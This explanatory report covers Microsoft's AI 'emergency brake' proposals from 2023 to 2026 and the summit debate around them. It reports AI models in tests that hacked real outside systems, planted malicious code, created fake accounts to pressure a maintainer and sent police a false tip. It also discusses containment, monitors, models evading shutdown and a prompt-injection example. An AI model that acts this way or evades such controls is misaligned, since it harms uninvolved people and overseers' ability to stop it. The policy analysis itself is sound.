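# Brad Smith's call for AI "emergency brakes" at the Dublin summit, October 2026

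## What Smith said in Dublin and what prompted it

Brad Smith, vice chair and president of Microsoft, told the International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026 that rogue behaviour by AI systems had made 2026 a "sobering year", and that safety laws had to catch up with the technology. In the days before the summit, he had also called for a way for people to shut down an AI system, or at least slow it, while it was running. He called this a "safety brake or emergency brake", and several news outlets adopted the second term.

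Smith was mostly worried about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running code, sending messages or operating other software. The agents that caused alarm in 2026 ran on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a handful of companies make.

The Irish government held the summit at the Royal Dublin Society as part of its presidency of the Council of the European Union, as The Irish Times (2026) noted. It opened a "European AI Innovation Month" that ended in Brussels on 17 November. The summit focused on Europe's competitiveness rather than AI safety. The Government of Ireland's *International AI Summit* website advertised an invitation-only event with themes of applied AI, computing infrastructure and the coming "AI opportunity". It listed governance among the supporting strands and presented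 it as a competitive advantage. But after the events of the summer, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president who opened the summit, also brought up hacking and "so-called rogue AI", which she said undermined trust in the technology, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026).

### The incidents behind the remarks

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 also placed a malicious package in a public repository from which programmers download code. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the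 behaviour misaligned, meaning at odds with what the developers intended. The models had discounted evidence that the targets were real and recklessly continued the task, but the company found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

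The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident in July. During a test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute stated in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attack. This weakens the explanation that the model attacked only because it thought the exercise was a game.

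Then, in October, Anthropic disclosed that during testing one of its models had sent the police a false tip about a murder. The main harm in the company cases was the intrusion into systems whose owners had no part in the test. Speakers in Dublin presented all of this as a sign of what more capable systems might do, not as a disaster.

All of these incidents happened during testing, and the word "rogue", which Smith and most of the press used, fits them only loosely. It suggests a system that has escaped its controls to pursue its own goals. Anthropic's account of its four cases describes models that kept doing their assigned task, but in a place where nobody meant them to do it. This matters for an emergency brake because an operator has to notice a problem before pulling it, and one who believes a test is sealed off from the world has little reason to look.

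### The BBC interview

Smith made his case at greatest length before he reached Dublin, on the BBC's *Big Boss Interview* podcast with Will Bain. The podcast came out on Sunday 11 October, and the BBC's written story followed the next day. The technology journalist Constantin (2026) described the interview in detail in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*. Smith called AI a "tool and a weapon" and said it was moving "faster than the speed of safety", which he thought was bad for both the public and the industry.

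One of the three measures Smith proposed was an emergency brake for any AI system that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water, transport and communications systems. He wanted a brake both at the companies that run the models and in the cloud infrastructure the models run on. Microsoft is a large owner of cloud infrastructure, so this duty would fall on his own company.

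Smith also called for a legal requirement to write incident reports, which are accounts of a failure or near miss. He argued that if agents "break loose" and get into somebody's systems, the victim should be told, as already happens after a data breach. The Jerusalem Post's *AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns*, which carried the Reuters report of the interview, listed notice to victims and incident reports as separate demands. A notice lets the owner of a breached system repair it, while a report helps people learn from the failure, and a company could do either without the other. Of all Smith's requests, these two most closely match the summer's incidents, in which a model had entered outsiders' systems.

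The last measure concerned whether government evaluators should sign off on frontier models before companies release them. Smith called this the biggest and most important of the three, though headlines about brakes and milk tended to obscure that ranking. It is a little unclear how firmly he asked for it, because Constantin's article described it in one place as something Smith wants and in another as a question of "whether" governments should do it. Reuters reported that he called for independent evaluators able to vet new developments.

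In his most widely repeated comparison, Smith told the BBC, "Your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI." He added that every carton of milk in a grocery store faces rules and inspection, and that passenger aircraft need certification before they fly. Whether the washing machine claim is literally true depends on the jurisdiction. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI by level of risk, so the claim is less accurate there than in the United States or Britain. Milk and aircraft are inspected before they reach the public, so the comparison supports his call for sign-off, but it gives little support to a brake that would stop an AI system partway through a task.

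Smith had used the milk carton comparison before. In February 2024 he asked, in Euronews' *Microsoft President on how AI is going to change life* (2024), whether the most powerful technology in the world should not have at least as much regulation as a carton of milk. He had called for brakes even earlier. *Microsoft chief says AI is 'not an existential risk' to mankind* (Pitchers, 2023) quoted him in June 2023 asking for "safety brakes" to keep AI under human control, and Microsoft published a blueprint that year proposing them for critical infrastructure. At the time he was also playing down the danger to humanity. The main change by October 2026 was that he had a run of real incidents to point to.

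Smith wanted Britain to lead. "They are the best," he said of the United Kingdom, crediting its AI Security Institute with the strongest technical capability in the world for testing models. He added that people in Washington do not look at London the way they look at Brussels, which he counted as a strength. But the institute sees models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers, so it has the skill that Smith's sign-off would need but no power to require it. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had told Reuters only that Britain would consider regulating advanced models if the current system proved insufficient. The institute's own July incident also shows that testing a frontier model carries risk, and compulsory sign-off would mean much more testing, though the incident does not refute Smith's view of the institute's expertise.

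AI regulation was already being debated in the United States when Smith spoke. Technology leaders had recently signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at a summit hosted by President Trump. *Microsoft's Brad Smith calls for global AI safety rules* (Sunil, 2026) describes it as a voluntary framework under which companies run their own security controls, with no legal force and no penalties. Smith called such pledges a good step but no longer enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for AI development to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI had argued for light regulation and said that the benefits of AI justified accepting some risks, though not a serious loss of control. Smith's position differed from both. He asked for binding rules, but no report of the interview mentions him asking for a slowdown. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also used the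 image of an emergency brake, in a post on X about pausing or shutting down a model in mid-task.

### The briefing and the speech

On Tuesday 13 October, the eve of the summit, Smith met a group of reporters in Dublin. Deccan Chronicle carried the news agency AFP's report of the meeting as *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026). Smith said that industry and governments must "act with urgency". He said AI needed what "everything else in life" already has, "real and effective safety standards", and that the public had to have confidence in them. He also said that companies in the industry obviously needed to "step up and do more". AFP gave as background the security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing.

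Brakes came up again around the time of this briefing, when Microsoft's first recommendation was that AI systems should have built-in "safety brakes" for users to apply if necessary, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). Smith thought the brakes were more important in systems that control critical infrastructure or any automated process, and said people must be able to shut such systems off or at least slow them down.

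Smith gave the speech on the Wednesday. He made the "sobering year" remark and called for laws on safety to keep pace with innovation. "No company or technology should be above the law," he said, and he wanted regulation that was sensible, balanced and mindful of innovation. He also told his own industry that some companies have an allergy to regulation and need to get over it. This was fairly blunt for an audience that had come to hear about competitiveness, though he took care to present regulation as compatible with business. The Irish Times' *AI’s impact on jobs market may take 25 years to play out* (2026) also reported his view that industry must face regulation to keep people safe, though its headline focused on his view of employment.

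### Hassabis's warning

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, spoke at the same summit on the same day. The laboratory's parent company had just confirmed a breach of its own. Hassabis called the year's hacking incidents "early warning shots" and said they had not been major because today's systems "aren't that powerful yet". He warned that they could become major "looking into next year and the next couple years" if companies and governments did not do more to secure the systems, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026).

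The condition and the vagueness of the date both matter. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google DeepMind Chair* (2026) summarised the remark as a warning of "major" incidents within two years, which is fair as long as the "if" is kept. Hassabis gave no probability and did not describe what a major incident would look like. He argued that the same weakness does more damage in a more capable system. The argument is plausible and does not depend on the 2026 incidents having hurt anyone, but it does depend on the weaknesses persisting as the systems improve. The UK institute found a small piece of evidence against that, since newer Claude models attacked less often in its replayed scenario. But those models also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may partly reflect their recognising a test.

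Smith and Hassabis both saw the incidents as a reason to act before something worse happened, and both thought companies and governments shared that duty. Both also looked to older industries as models. Smith cited milk and aircraft, while Hassabis thought AI could take ideas from biology and the nuclear sector. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reported that Hassabis, like Smith, wanted a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities.

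Their remedies differed in who would run them and how fixed they would be. Hassabis said that the world would eventually need an international regulatory framework and treated the case for an international body as self-evident. Smith also wanted global rules, but he looked to one country with a strong testing institute to lead the way. Hassabis wanted a certification process, built up "dynamically", that would be proportionate to the risks and could "quickly change" as the technology developed. Smith's comparisons suggest more settled standards, of the sort that a dairy or an aircraft maker can look up. The two ideas could be combined in a law that requires certification but leaves the tests to a body that revises them every few months. The hard question is how much a legislature should hand over to such a body, and neither man is reported to have answered it in Dublin.

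Hassabis and Smith also differed on when to intervene. Hassabis talked about securing and certifying systems in advance. Smith wanted that too, but his brake is for when those measures fail.

### Which brake, and in whose hands

The phrase "emergency brake" comes from the BBC interview, and it is unclear whether Smith repeated it in his Dublin speech. According to The News International's headline material, he pushed for "safety brakes" at the summit, but the story itself mentions the brakes right after describing his briefing to journalists beforehand, which is the likelier source. The paper's quotations from the speech are about the law and the year's events. "Emergency brakes at the Dublin summit" is therefore best read as shorthand for a four-day campaign, from the podcast to the speech.

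The accounts differ on which systems the brake would cover, as well as on what to call it. Constantin describes a brake for AI that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure. The News International describes one for AI systems in general and says it matters most for infrastructure. The summer's incidents would have fallen under the broader version, but none would clearly have fallen under the narrower one, because the models were attacking software from inside a test rather than running a power grid or a vehicle.

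Accounts of who would hold the brake vary too. Constantin placed it with the companies that run the models and in the cloud beneath them. The News International wrote that users would have it. *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (Revell, 2026) described an emergency brake for developers. These groups have very different powers. A customer can perhaps halt one agent's task, a developer can withdraw a model from everybody, and a cloud company can cut off the machines the model runs on, along with whatever else depends on them. Smith may well have meant all of them to have some kind of brake, but he is not reported to have said which of them would have to act first, or whether a government could order them to.

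The reports also disagree on what pulling the brake does. Constantin noted that people often call the device a kill switch, which suggests a single, final act. The News International reported that Smith accepted that slowing a system down might be enough. For an AI that is balancing an electricity network, slowing down and handing control back to people could be much safer than a sudden stop. Microsoft first proposed its safety brakes in 2023 for systems of that sort.

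## Microsoft's 2023 proposal for safety brakes on critical infrastructure

Microsoft proposed safety brakes on 25 May 2023 as the second of five points in *Governing AI*, a white paper on how governments should regulate the technology. The proposed brakes are fail-safes for AI that runs systems such as the electricity grid, the water supply or city traffic. A fail-safe is designed so that a fault leaves the system in a safe condition.

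The other four points were broader. Microsoft wanted governments to build on a risk management framework that NIST, the US standards agency, had finished that January, and it wanted a new regulator to license the most capable AI models. It also called for more openness about AI and better access to computing for academics and nonprofits, and it proposed joint projects between governments and companies. The licensing plan overlaps with the brakes because both depend on licensed data centres. Much of the argument about the white paper was about licensing.

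Smith supported the proposal by comparing AI with older machines. His favourite example was the lift, which people came to trust after Elisha Otis cut the cable of his own lift in front of a crowd in 1854 and its brake held. He also cited circuit breakers, school buses and high-speed trains. At the launch he compared AI with food safety, according to Treasury & Risk (2023), and he made a similar comparison in later interviews, using a milk carton as the example.

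### The four steps

The government would first define which AI systems need a brake. Microsoft noted that the US Secretary of Homeland Security already identifies critical infrastructure, and that the cybersecurity agency CISA lists 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Most AI within those sectors would be exempt, including office productivity tools and customer service agents. As a starting point for discussion, Microsoft suggested covering systems that act on large networks, handle physical inputs and outputs, work with at least some autonomy, and could cause large-scale harm.

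Microsoft joined these criteria with an "and", so a system would apparently have to meet all of them, which makes the class narrow. Software that balances a regional grid would qualify, but an AI agent that only writes code or sends messages probably would not. Microsoft gave no threshold for "large-scale". It also did not discuss AI that only advises a human controller, which is a difficult case if the controller nearly always takes the advice.

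The law would then require somebody to build the brake into the system's design. Smith's foreword gives this job to operators, while the chapter gives it to "system developers". The difference matters because a water company that buys its control software cannot easily redesign it, and the maker of a general-purpose model may not know that anyone has connected the model to a pumping station. "System developers" may well mean the firm that builds the control system around the model, but Microsoft did not define the term.

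The system would have to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and disengage or shut down if it behaved in an unintended way, regardless of who built it. Microsoft did not define what behavior would count as unintended. For example, a grid controller that cuts power to one district to save the rest of the network may be working as designed but look faulty to the person watching it.

It is also unclear whether the brake would work automatically or wait for a person. The requirement to detect trouble suggests an automatic brake, like Otis's. But Microsoft also wrote that the right people should be ready to use the brake "quickly" to slow or halt a system. It set no specific time limit, although a power grid fault, which can spread in seconds, needs a faster response than a badly timed traffic light, which can wait for a phone call. Microsoft also did not explain what should take over the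 pumps or the grid once the AI had disengaged.

Under the third step, operators would regularly test and monitor their systems, and the government would make sure that they did. Microsoft wanted them to test the whole system where they planned to use it, because a model that behaves well by itself may behave differently when connected to a particular grid. Microsoft also said it should be "provable" that people could stay in control at all times. But a few pages later it acknowledged that it had sometimes discovered the outer limits of a model's abilities only through controlled releases to users. If developers cannot fully predict a model, a proof of control has to show that the brake works whatever the model does. Microsoft did not explain how an operator might show this. It also set no interval between tests and no pass mark, and did not say whether an operator would ever have to use the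 brake on a live system.

The last step would require AI that controls designated infrastructure to run only in licensed data centres. To get a licence, the owner of a data centre would have to build in a second, separate way to intervene in case the brake in the application failed. In *Governing AI*, a podcast recording of his launch speech in Washington, Smith gave the example of a power company that can slow a model down or turn it off "if something is going awry". The data centre would be able to do the same. The owner would also have to meet requirements for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and perhaps comply with export controls.

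A second brake is useful if the first one fails or if nobody at the power company notices the problem. But Microsoft did not specify whether the data centre would have to wait for the power company's request or a regulator's order, or could cut off a grid controller against the power company's wishes. These rules would determine who was to blame for a blackout. Microsoft also allowed infrastructure companies to run their own licensed data centres. A single company would then control both brakes, and the second would protect against faulty software but not against managers who were slow or reluctant to shut the system down.

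Microsoft raised one objection to its own plan, that an AI system more capable than people might override the brake, or predict how its operators would respond and work around them. It answered that the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found them not capable enough to evade human oversight or become hard to shut down. This answer fairly described the models of early 2023 but gave no reason to expect a brake to work on a stronger model. Microsoft more or less conceded this by calling for continued research and then turning to the licensing of frontier models.

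Microsoft addressed the chapter to governments and did not promise in it to install a brake in any of its own systems. Its commitments elsewhere in the white paper include following the NIST framework, having independent experts attack its high-risk systems before deployment, and publishing a yearly transparency report.

### Brussels, Delhi and the Senate

Smith took the plan to Brussels on 29 June 2023, the same month as his interview with Euronews, while the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, Smith (2023) repeated the steps almost unchanged and connected them with the duties that the Act would place on developers of high-risk systems. He added an argument that governments should put safety brakes into a voluntary G7 code without waiting for the Act, and that the G7 countries would then write the code into their national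 systems. He also suggested that AI for critical infrastructure might eventually need international agencies modelled on the one for civil aviation.

The voluntary code was meant as a stopgap and could have been in place sooner than legislation, but it was weaker than the white paper's proposal. In Smith's own account of the lift's history, city building codes made the brakes compulsory. A voluntary code would have relied on each government to make AI brakes compulsory.

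Microsoft also issued national editions of *Governing AI*. The Indian edition, which OnMSFT reported on 24 August, came out while India held the G20 presidency. It has the same steps in nearly the same words, but it omits the passage on Homeland Security and CISA and names no Indian body to do their job. The Japanese edition also has a chapter on brakes. Microsoft was evidently offering a template, and each country would have had to decide which authority would draw up the list of systems.

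The plan came closest to legislation in Washington. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a framework for an AI law, with licences for companies developing high-risk AI and an independent body to oversee them. Smith endorsed it before their subcommittee on 12 September. His written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023), is the clearest version of the brake proposal. Developers would build the brake, and deployers, the organisations that put the system to use, would have to prove that they can operate it. He pointed out that American rules require school buses to have emergency brakes and drivers to learn how to use them.

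Smith also admitted in the testimony that "relatively few" AI systems yet had enough control over critical infrastructure to need a brake, but he did not think this justified delay. His argument has some force, because rules are easier to build into a technology's design if they are written before an industry depends on it. But he was also asking Congress to regulate a class of products that barely existed, with no accidents to learn from.

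Smith's spoken remarks were looser than the white paper. According to the hearing record, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), he told senators that there should be safety brakes "especially" for AI that controls critical infrastructure. He had also used "especially" at the launch. The word allows for brakes on other systems, which the four steps do not cover, so the confusion in 2026 over which systems Smith had in mind goes back to 2023. He also told Senator Jon Ossoff that there should be safety systems at "one, two, or all three levels", meaning the model, the application and the data centre, whereas the white paper had required them at two or more.

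### Licensing and the large cloud companies

Most early criticism was about the new agency and the licences. The Washington Times (2023) opened its report on the white paper by saying Big Tech's solution to the dangers of its own products was "big government". Fortune (2023) expected controversy because some people feared regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules meant to restrain them.

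Microsoft was open to this criticism because it rents out data centres. The AI Now Institute's *FTC Cloud Solicitation for Public Comments* (2023), submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission that June, argued that a handful of cloud companies already had great market power, since even new AI firms had to get computing credits from them or make other deals with them. The submission was about cloud markets in general, not safety brakes. But if it was right, a law confining some AI to licensed data centres could have given customers another reason to rent from the same few companies.

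Hawley wanted licences but shared the worry, telling Axios (2023) in July that a "hugely onerous regime" that only the major companies could satisfy would defeat the purpose. Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights worried instead that technology companies would welcome regulation in general and then object to every actual bill.

Smith expected people to say that the plan suited Microsoft. In the launch speech he said that the company fitted in "at every layer" of the proposed system, but that it would be a huge mistake to think the plan was only about big companies. He argued that any company could build a data centre and that many infrastructure providers already ran their own. After the Senate hearing, GeekWire suggested to him that few firms would have the lawyers and money for licensing. Smith agreed that this was critical and said that a regime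 open to only a small number of companies would be "a huge step backwards". He wanted to require licences only for the most powerful and highest-risk uses.

These answers show that small companies would be allowed to apply, but not that they could afford to. A cloud company can spread the cost of security and a second brake over thousands of customers, while a town's water utility has to pay for them alone. Smith acknowledged the problem each time it came up but did not suggest a remedy, such as a simpler licence for small operators.

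The objection is stronger against licences for AI models, where a start-up might never get to compete, than against the brakes. The brakes would have applied to a few systems run by organisations that are used to safety rules. They would also have been easier to enforce than licences. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Senate hearing that most models, even very large ones, would fit on a big USB drive, and that people could train them in a data centre anywhere in the world. He concluded that governments could effectively regulate the use and deployment of models but would find it hard to regulate their creation. The brakes would have regulated models in use at fixed sites such as power stations.

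### Whether infrastructure was the right target

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the senators that transparency, efforts to reduce bias and ethical principles were "half measures". He argued that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether a system should exist at all. He wanted outright bans on practices such as predictive policing, emotion recognition and biometric surveillance in public places.

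Hartzog did not single out the brakes, but his examples show how little they would cover. A brake responds to unintended behaviour, but a surveillance system can cause harm while working as its owner intends. Smith agreed that it was no time for half measures. He called licensing "indispensable" for some high-risk uses but not sufficient for everything, and wanted existing agencies, such as the one that approves medicines, to learn to assess AI in their own fields. This division of labour is reasonable, and it makes the safety brake one narrow tool among several.

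Dally thought the danger was exaggerated and described uncontrollable general AI as science fiction. He recommended putting a person between a model's output and anything that could cause grievous harm. That person would have to approve an action before it happened, whereas a brake lets the AI act and stops it if it goes wrong. Approval is safer where there is time for it. A brake makes more sense where AI is useful because it reacts faster than people, as it might be on an electricity grid, since waiting for approval would remove much of that benefit.

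### What became of it in Congress

When he opened the September hearing, Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican on the same subcommittee, thought Congress was not nearly ready to write a good AI bill and would more likely take "baby steps". Smith told GeekWire that day that he guessed some legislation might start to move in 2024 and that the White House would act sooner.

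Congress enacted neither the licensing regime in the senators' framework nor a general requirement for safety brakes. In June 2026, Khan (2026) wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology that Washington was still "searching for a federal approach". By then the White House had issued an executive order on advanced AI, two members of the House had a draft of the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI had published a blueprint for a federal framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* that Smith complained in July that the Trump administration's approach lacked transparency and did not give companies the clear rules they needed.

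## Microsoft's 2026 design for containing a model and stopping it

Microsoft's most specific account of the emergency brake came from its chief executive, Satya Nadella. On 10 October 2026, four days before Smith's speech in Dublin, Nadella posted an essay on X about how organisations should run AI models they cannot fully trust. He also published it on his website as *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). "Super Intelligence" here means AI. Sunil traced this usage to an executive order in which President Trump told the federal government to adopt the term.

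Nadella began by pointing out that engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code, but nobody can yet trace a frontier model's behaviour to particular training data or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Companies nevertheless give models their most sensitive data and let them take "mission-critical actions". He concluded that a company remains responsible for what a model does on its behalf, whatever the model's maker has promised.

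### Treating a model as an insider

In computer security, an insider is someone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, such as an employee or a contractor. Nadella wanted companies to treat every frontier model as an insider risk, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. He reasoned that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, even if it isn't malicious. Companies have managed human insiders for decades by checking their identities, granting only the access their jobs need, keeping records and setting boundaries.

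The brake is part of what Nadella called containment, one of the essay's seven principles. Containment means that something other than the model limits what the model can reach and do. "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start," he wrote. A compromised model is one that an attacker has taken over or corrupted. The assumption mainly affects timing, because a company that makes it will limit a model before any sign of trouble instead of waiting for the first accident, as it might if it trusted the model.

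Nadella compared containment to an emergency brake and wrote that an authorised person should always be able to pause a model or shut it down "mid-task". Sunil quoted him as writing "any authorized person", but Nadella's website has "an". *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes it as "an". "Any" would suggest that each authorised person can act alone, while "an" would let a company reserve the decision for one officer. Nadella did not explain who grants the authority, or whether a model's maker, a cloud company or a government could hold it. He probably meant the organisation that uses the model, since he wanted organisations to decide for themselves what a model can access and do.

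### Why the controls sit outside the model

Nadella's central rule is that the controls on a model must be outside it. He distinguished the model from two other parts of an AI agent, the harness and the action space. The harness is the program that sends instructions to the model, passes the model's requests to other software and returns the results. The action space is the set of things the agent can do.

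Suppose a company uses an agent to pay invoices. The model reads an invoice and requests a payment. The harness sends the request to a permission check, which is ordinary software with fixed rules, such as a list of approved suppliers and a spending limit. If the request passes, the payment goes out and a separate log records it. A manager can stop the agent without the model's cooperation by halting the harness or cancelling the agent's permission to pay.

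If the company had written the spending limit only into the model's instructions, hidden text in an invoice could trick the model into ignoring the limit, or the model could misread it. Either fault alone would defeat both the agent's judgement and the control on the agent. A check outside the model would still refuse the resulting request.

Nadella traced this rule to a 1970s principle that whatever enforces a program's permissions must be out of the program's reach. Security engineers call this a reference monitor. One advantage is that a company can use it without first solving alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue what its developers intend. Nadella explicitly set that problem aside. Fixed rules are also much easier to test than a model whose answers vary from one run to the next.

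But a permission check evaluates only one request at a time. It would approve a payment to a listed supplier who was sending false invoices, and it could miss a series of permitted actions that together did harm. People can also make mistakes when they build and configure the controls. In the four cases that Anthropic disclosed in the summer, a misconfiguration gave the models internet access they should not have had. Continuously testing the entire system, including its response to failures and attacks, is one of Nadella's principles and might have caught that mistake. He also wrote that more advanced models would need more advanced containment, with common standards for it.

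Several of his other principles would help whoever operates the brake see what the model is doing. He wanted every meaningful action to leave "tamper-proof human readable evidence", so that people could reconstruct how a result came about without relying on the model's account. He also called it non-negotiable that people can read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers or acts. He rejected "neuralese", reasoning in a form that people cannot read, as an excuse for opacity. But he conceded that nobody knows how to make what a model writes consistently faithful to what it is doing, which makes a record of actions better evidence than the model's own explanation.

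Nadella did not say who should watch these records or how quickly that person should respond. An agent may take hundreds of actions while someone reads about one, in which case the log will be more useful for an investigation than for an emergency stop. A company could have a second model watch the first and raise an alarm. Nadella encouraged companies to use models to test one another, and he wanted no model to check its own work or be the only support for an important outcome. He also acknowledged that having one opaque model watch another gives a company "nested black boxes". He again proposed keeping the controls, and the evidence that auditors use, independent of the model.

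The last principle applies after a failure. Nadella wanted companies to tell the people affected promptly and to share with the rest of the industry which controls had failed. He also wanted them to share details of the agent's set-up that affect its behaviour while it runs, which makes sense because the same model may behave differently in another harness.

Parts of this design already exist as software. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes managing agent identities, setting tool permissions and monitoring actions as a growing part of the company's own work on risk. Developers can also use Microsoft's ASSERT and Agent Control Specification tools to test agents against their own policies and place controls at critical points in an agent's work.

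### The draft code of September 2026

On 14 September, a month before the essay, Microsoft published a draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" for how its models should behave. It came from Microsoft AI, the division under Mustafa Suleyman that builds the company's own models. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened the draft to public consultation, so it was not yet settled company policy. Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

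*Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reported that, under the draft, Microsoft's models must not resist shutdown or hide their reasoning. Developers have to train this behaviour into the model and then test whether the training worked. Nadella's brake is supposed to work even if the training fails. The two approaches fit together reasonably well, since training makes resistance less likely and outside controls limit the damage if a model resists anyway. The rule on reasoning also supports Nadella's demand for a readable chain of thought, though the rule alone cannot guarantee that the chain of thought is accurate.

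The code covers only the models that Microsoft builds, such as MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, an agentic coding model in its programming tools GitHub Copilot and VS Code. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the code does not apply to the models Microsoft hosts for other developers. That is a serious limit, because the models in the year's incidents came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A customer who runs another company's model on Microsoft's cloud has to rely on that company's rules and on outside controls like those Nadella described.

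Suleyman had separated containment from alignment in an earlier essay, Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He used containment to mean securing and controlling a system, and alignment to mean making it "care" enough about humans not to harm them. He argued that containment was necessary for systems that keep getting smarter than people. In December 2025 he went further and pledged to stop work on any system with the potential to "run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). He thought this position was fairly novel in the industry. It was less unusual by the time of the draft code, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were all calling for slower development.

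### What Microsoft requires of itself

In July 2023, two months after the white paper, Microsoft (2023) pledged to use layers of safety measures to keep its high-risk models and applications "within human control", but it did not specify how anyone would measure control. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025, revised February 2026) is more exact and contains the company's procedure for deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to release.

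Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with benchmarks for general abilities such as reasoning, planning and software engineering. It runs these benchmarks during the main phase of training, after each phase, before release, and then at least every six months. A model that does well enough gets a deeper assessment, in which testers try to bring out its full abilities, for example by giving it better tools or retraining it for the task. Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical on each dangerous capability it tracks.

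One of these capabilities is advanced autonomy. A model rates low if it can complete only a few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour. It rates medium if it can do the equivalent of a few hours of human work but needs help when something complicated goes wrong. It rates high if it can do several days' worth of varied work and correct complex errors by itself, or if it can do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. It rates critical if it could fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

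Microsoft may release a model rated low or medium under its ordinary rules. A high or critical rating triggers further review, stronger security and measures to reduce the risk. Microsoft then tests the model again and can release it only if the rating has fallen to low or medium. If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, it promises to "pause development and deployment" until it can. The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on release and must also be satisfied that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

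It is harder to see how this works for autonomy than for weapons. Developers can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, but a customer who buys an agent usually wants it to work for days without help. Microsoft's examples of safety measures, such as refusals, guidance for users, monitoring and a phased release, would not obviously reduce the amount of work a model can do from several days' worth to a few hours'. Microsoft lets assessors consider safeguards in the surrounding system, so outside controls like Nadella's might lower the rating. However, the autonomy levels describe what a model can do, not how well it is contained.

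Loss of control is even closer to the purpose of a brake. Microsoft defines it as a model's ability to undermine human control so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. The company began tracking this capability only in the 2026 revision and has set no levels for it. It is still researching how to test for it before release and how much risk to accept. Waiting makes some sense, since a threshold without a valid test could give false assurance. But for now, no particular result on loss of control would automatically hold back a model. Only the general promise to pause would apply, and Microsoft's executives would decide when a risk was serious enough.

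The promised pause differs from an emergency brake because it stops a company from building or releasing a model, whereas Nadella wanted a person to be able to interrupt a model while it is working. Microsoft's procedure includes monitoring and a response to serious incidents, but it does not specifically require a means of stopping a model mid-task.

Models from other companies mostly fall outside the procedure. Microsoft screens such a model if it has retrained it using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If Microsoft does not know how much computing the original took, the cut-off is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Microsoft's broader AI rules still apply to the other models it deploys.

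### What Smith himself endorsed

News coverage tended to merge Smith's proposals with Nadella's. *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI* (Leong, 2026), for instance, presented the interview and the essay together as a series of warnings from Microsoft. Smith and Nadella did agree on the brake and on telling people about failures. Smith's proposed cloud brake necessarily sits outside the model, so it is compatible with Nadella's rule about separation.

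The reports of Smith's October remarks do not show him endorsing the rest of Nadella's design (such as the assumption that every model is compromised, the tamper-proof records or the use of several models) or the draft code's ban on resisting shutdown. The essay appeared a day before his BBC interview, which suggests some coordination. He may well agree with all of it, but it is safer to attribute these ideas to Nadella and Suleyman.

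Smith and Nadella also differed on who should make the rules. Smith asked for laws, including a legal duty to file incident reports. Nadella asked for new industry standards where existing ones fall short, and did not mention legislation. Sunil read Nadella's position as an apparent rebuff to Trump's call for AI companies to regulate themselves. That seems too strong, because companies can write industry standards without government, and Nadella's seven principles would fit into a voluntary scheme.

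### The 2023 and 2026 proposals compared

| | Microsoft's white paper, 2023 | Smith, October 2026 | Nadella, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
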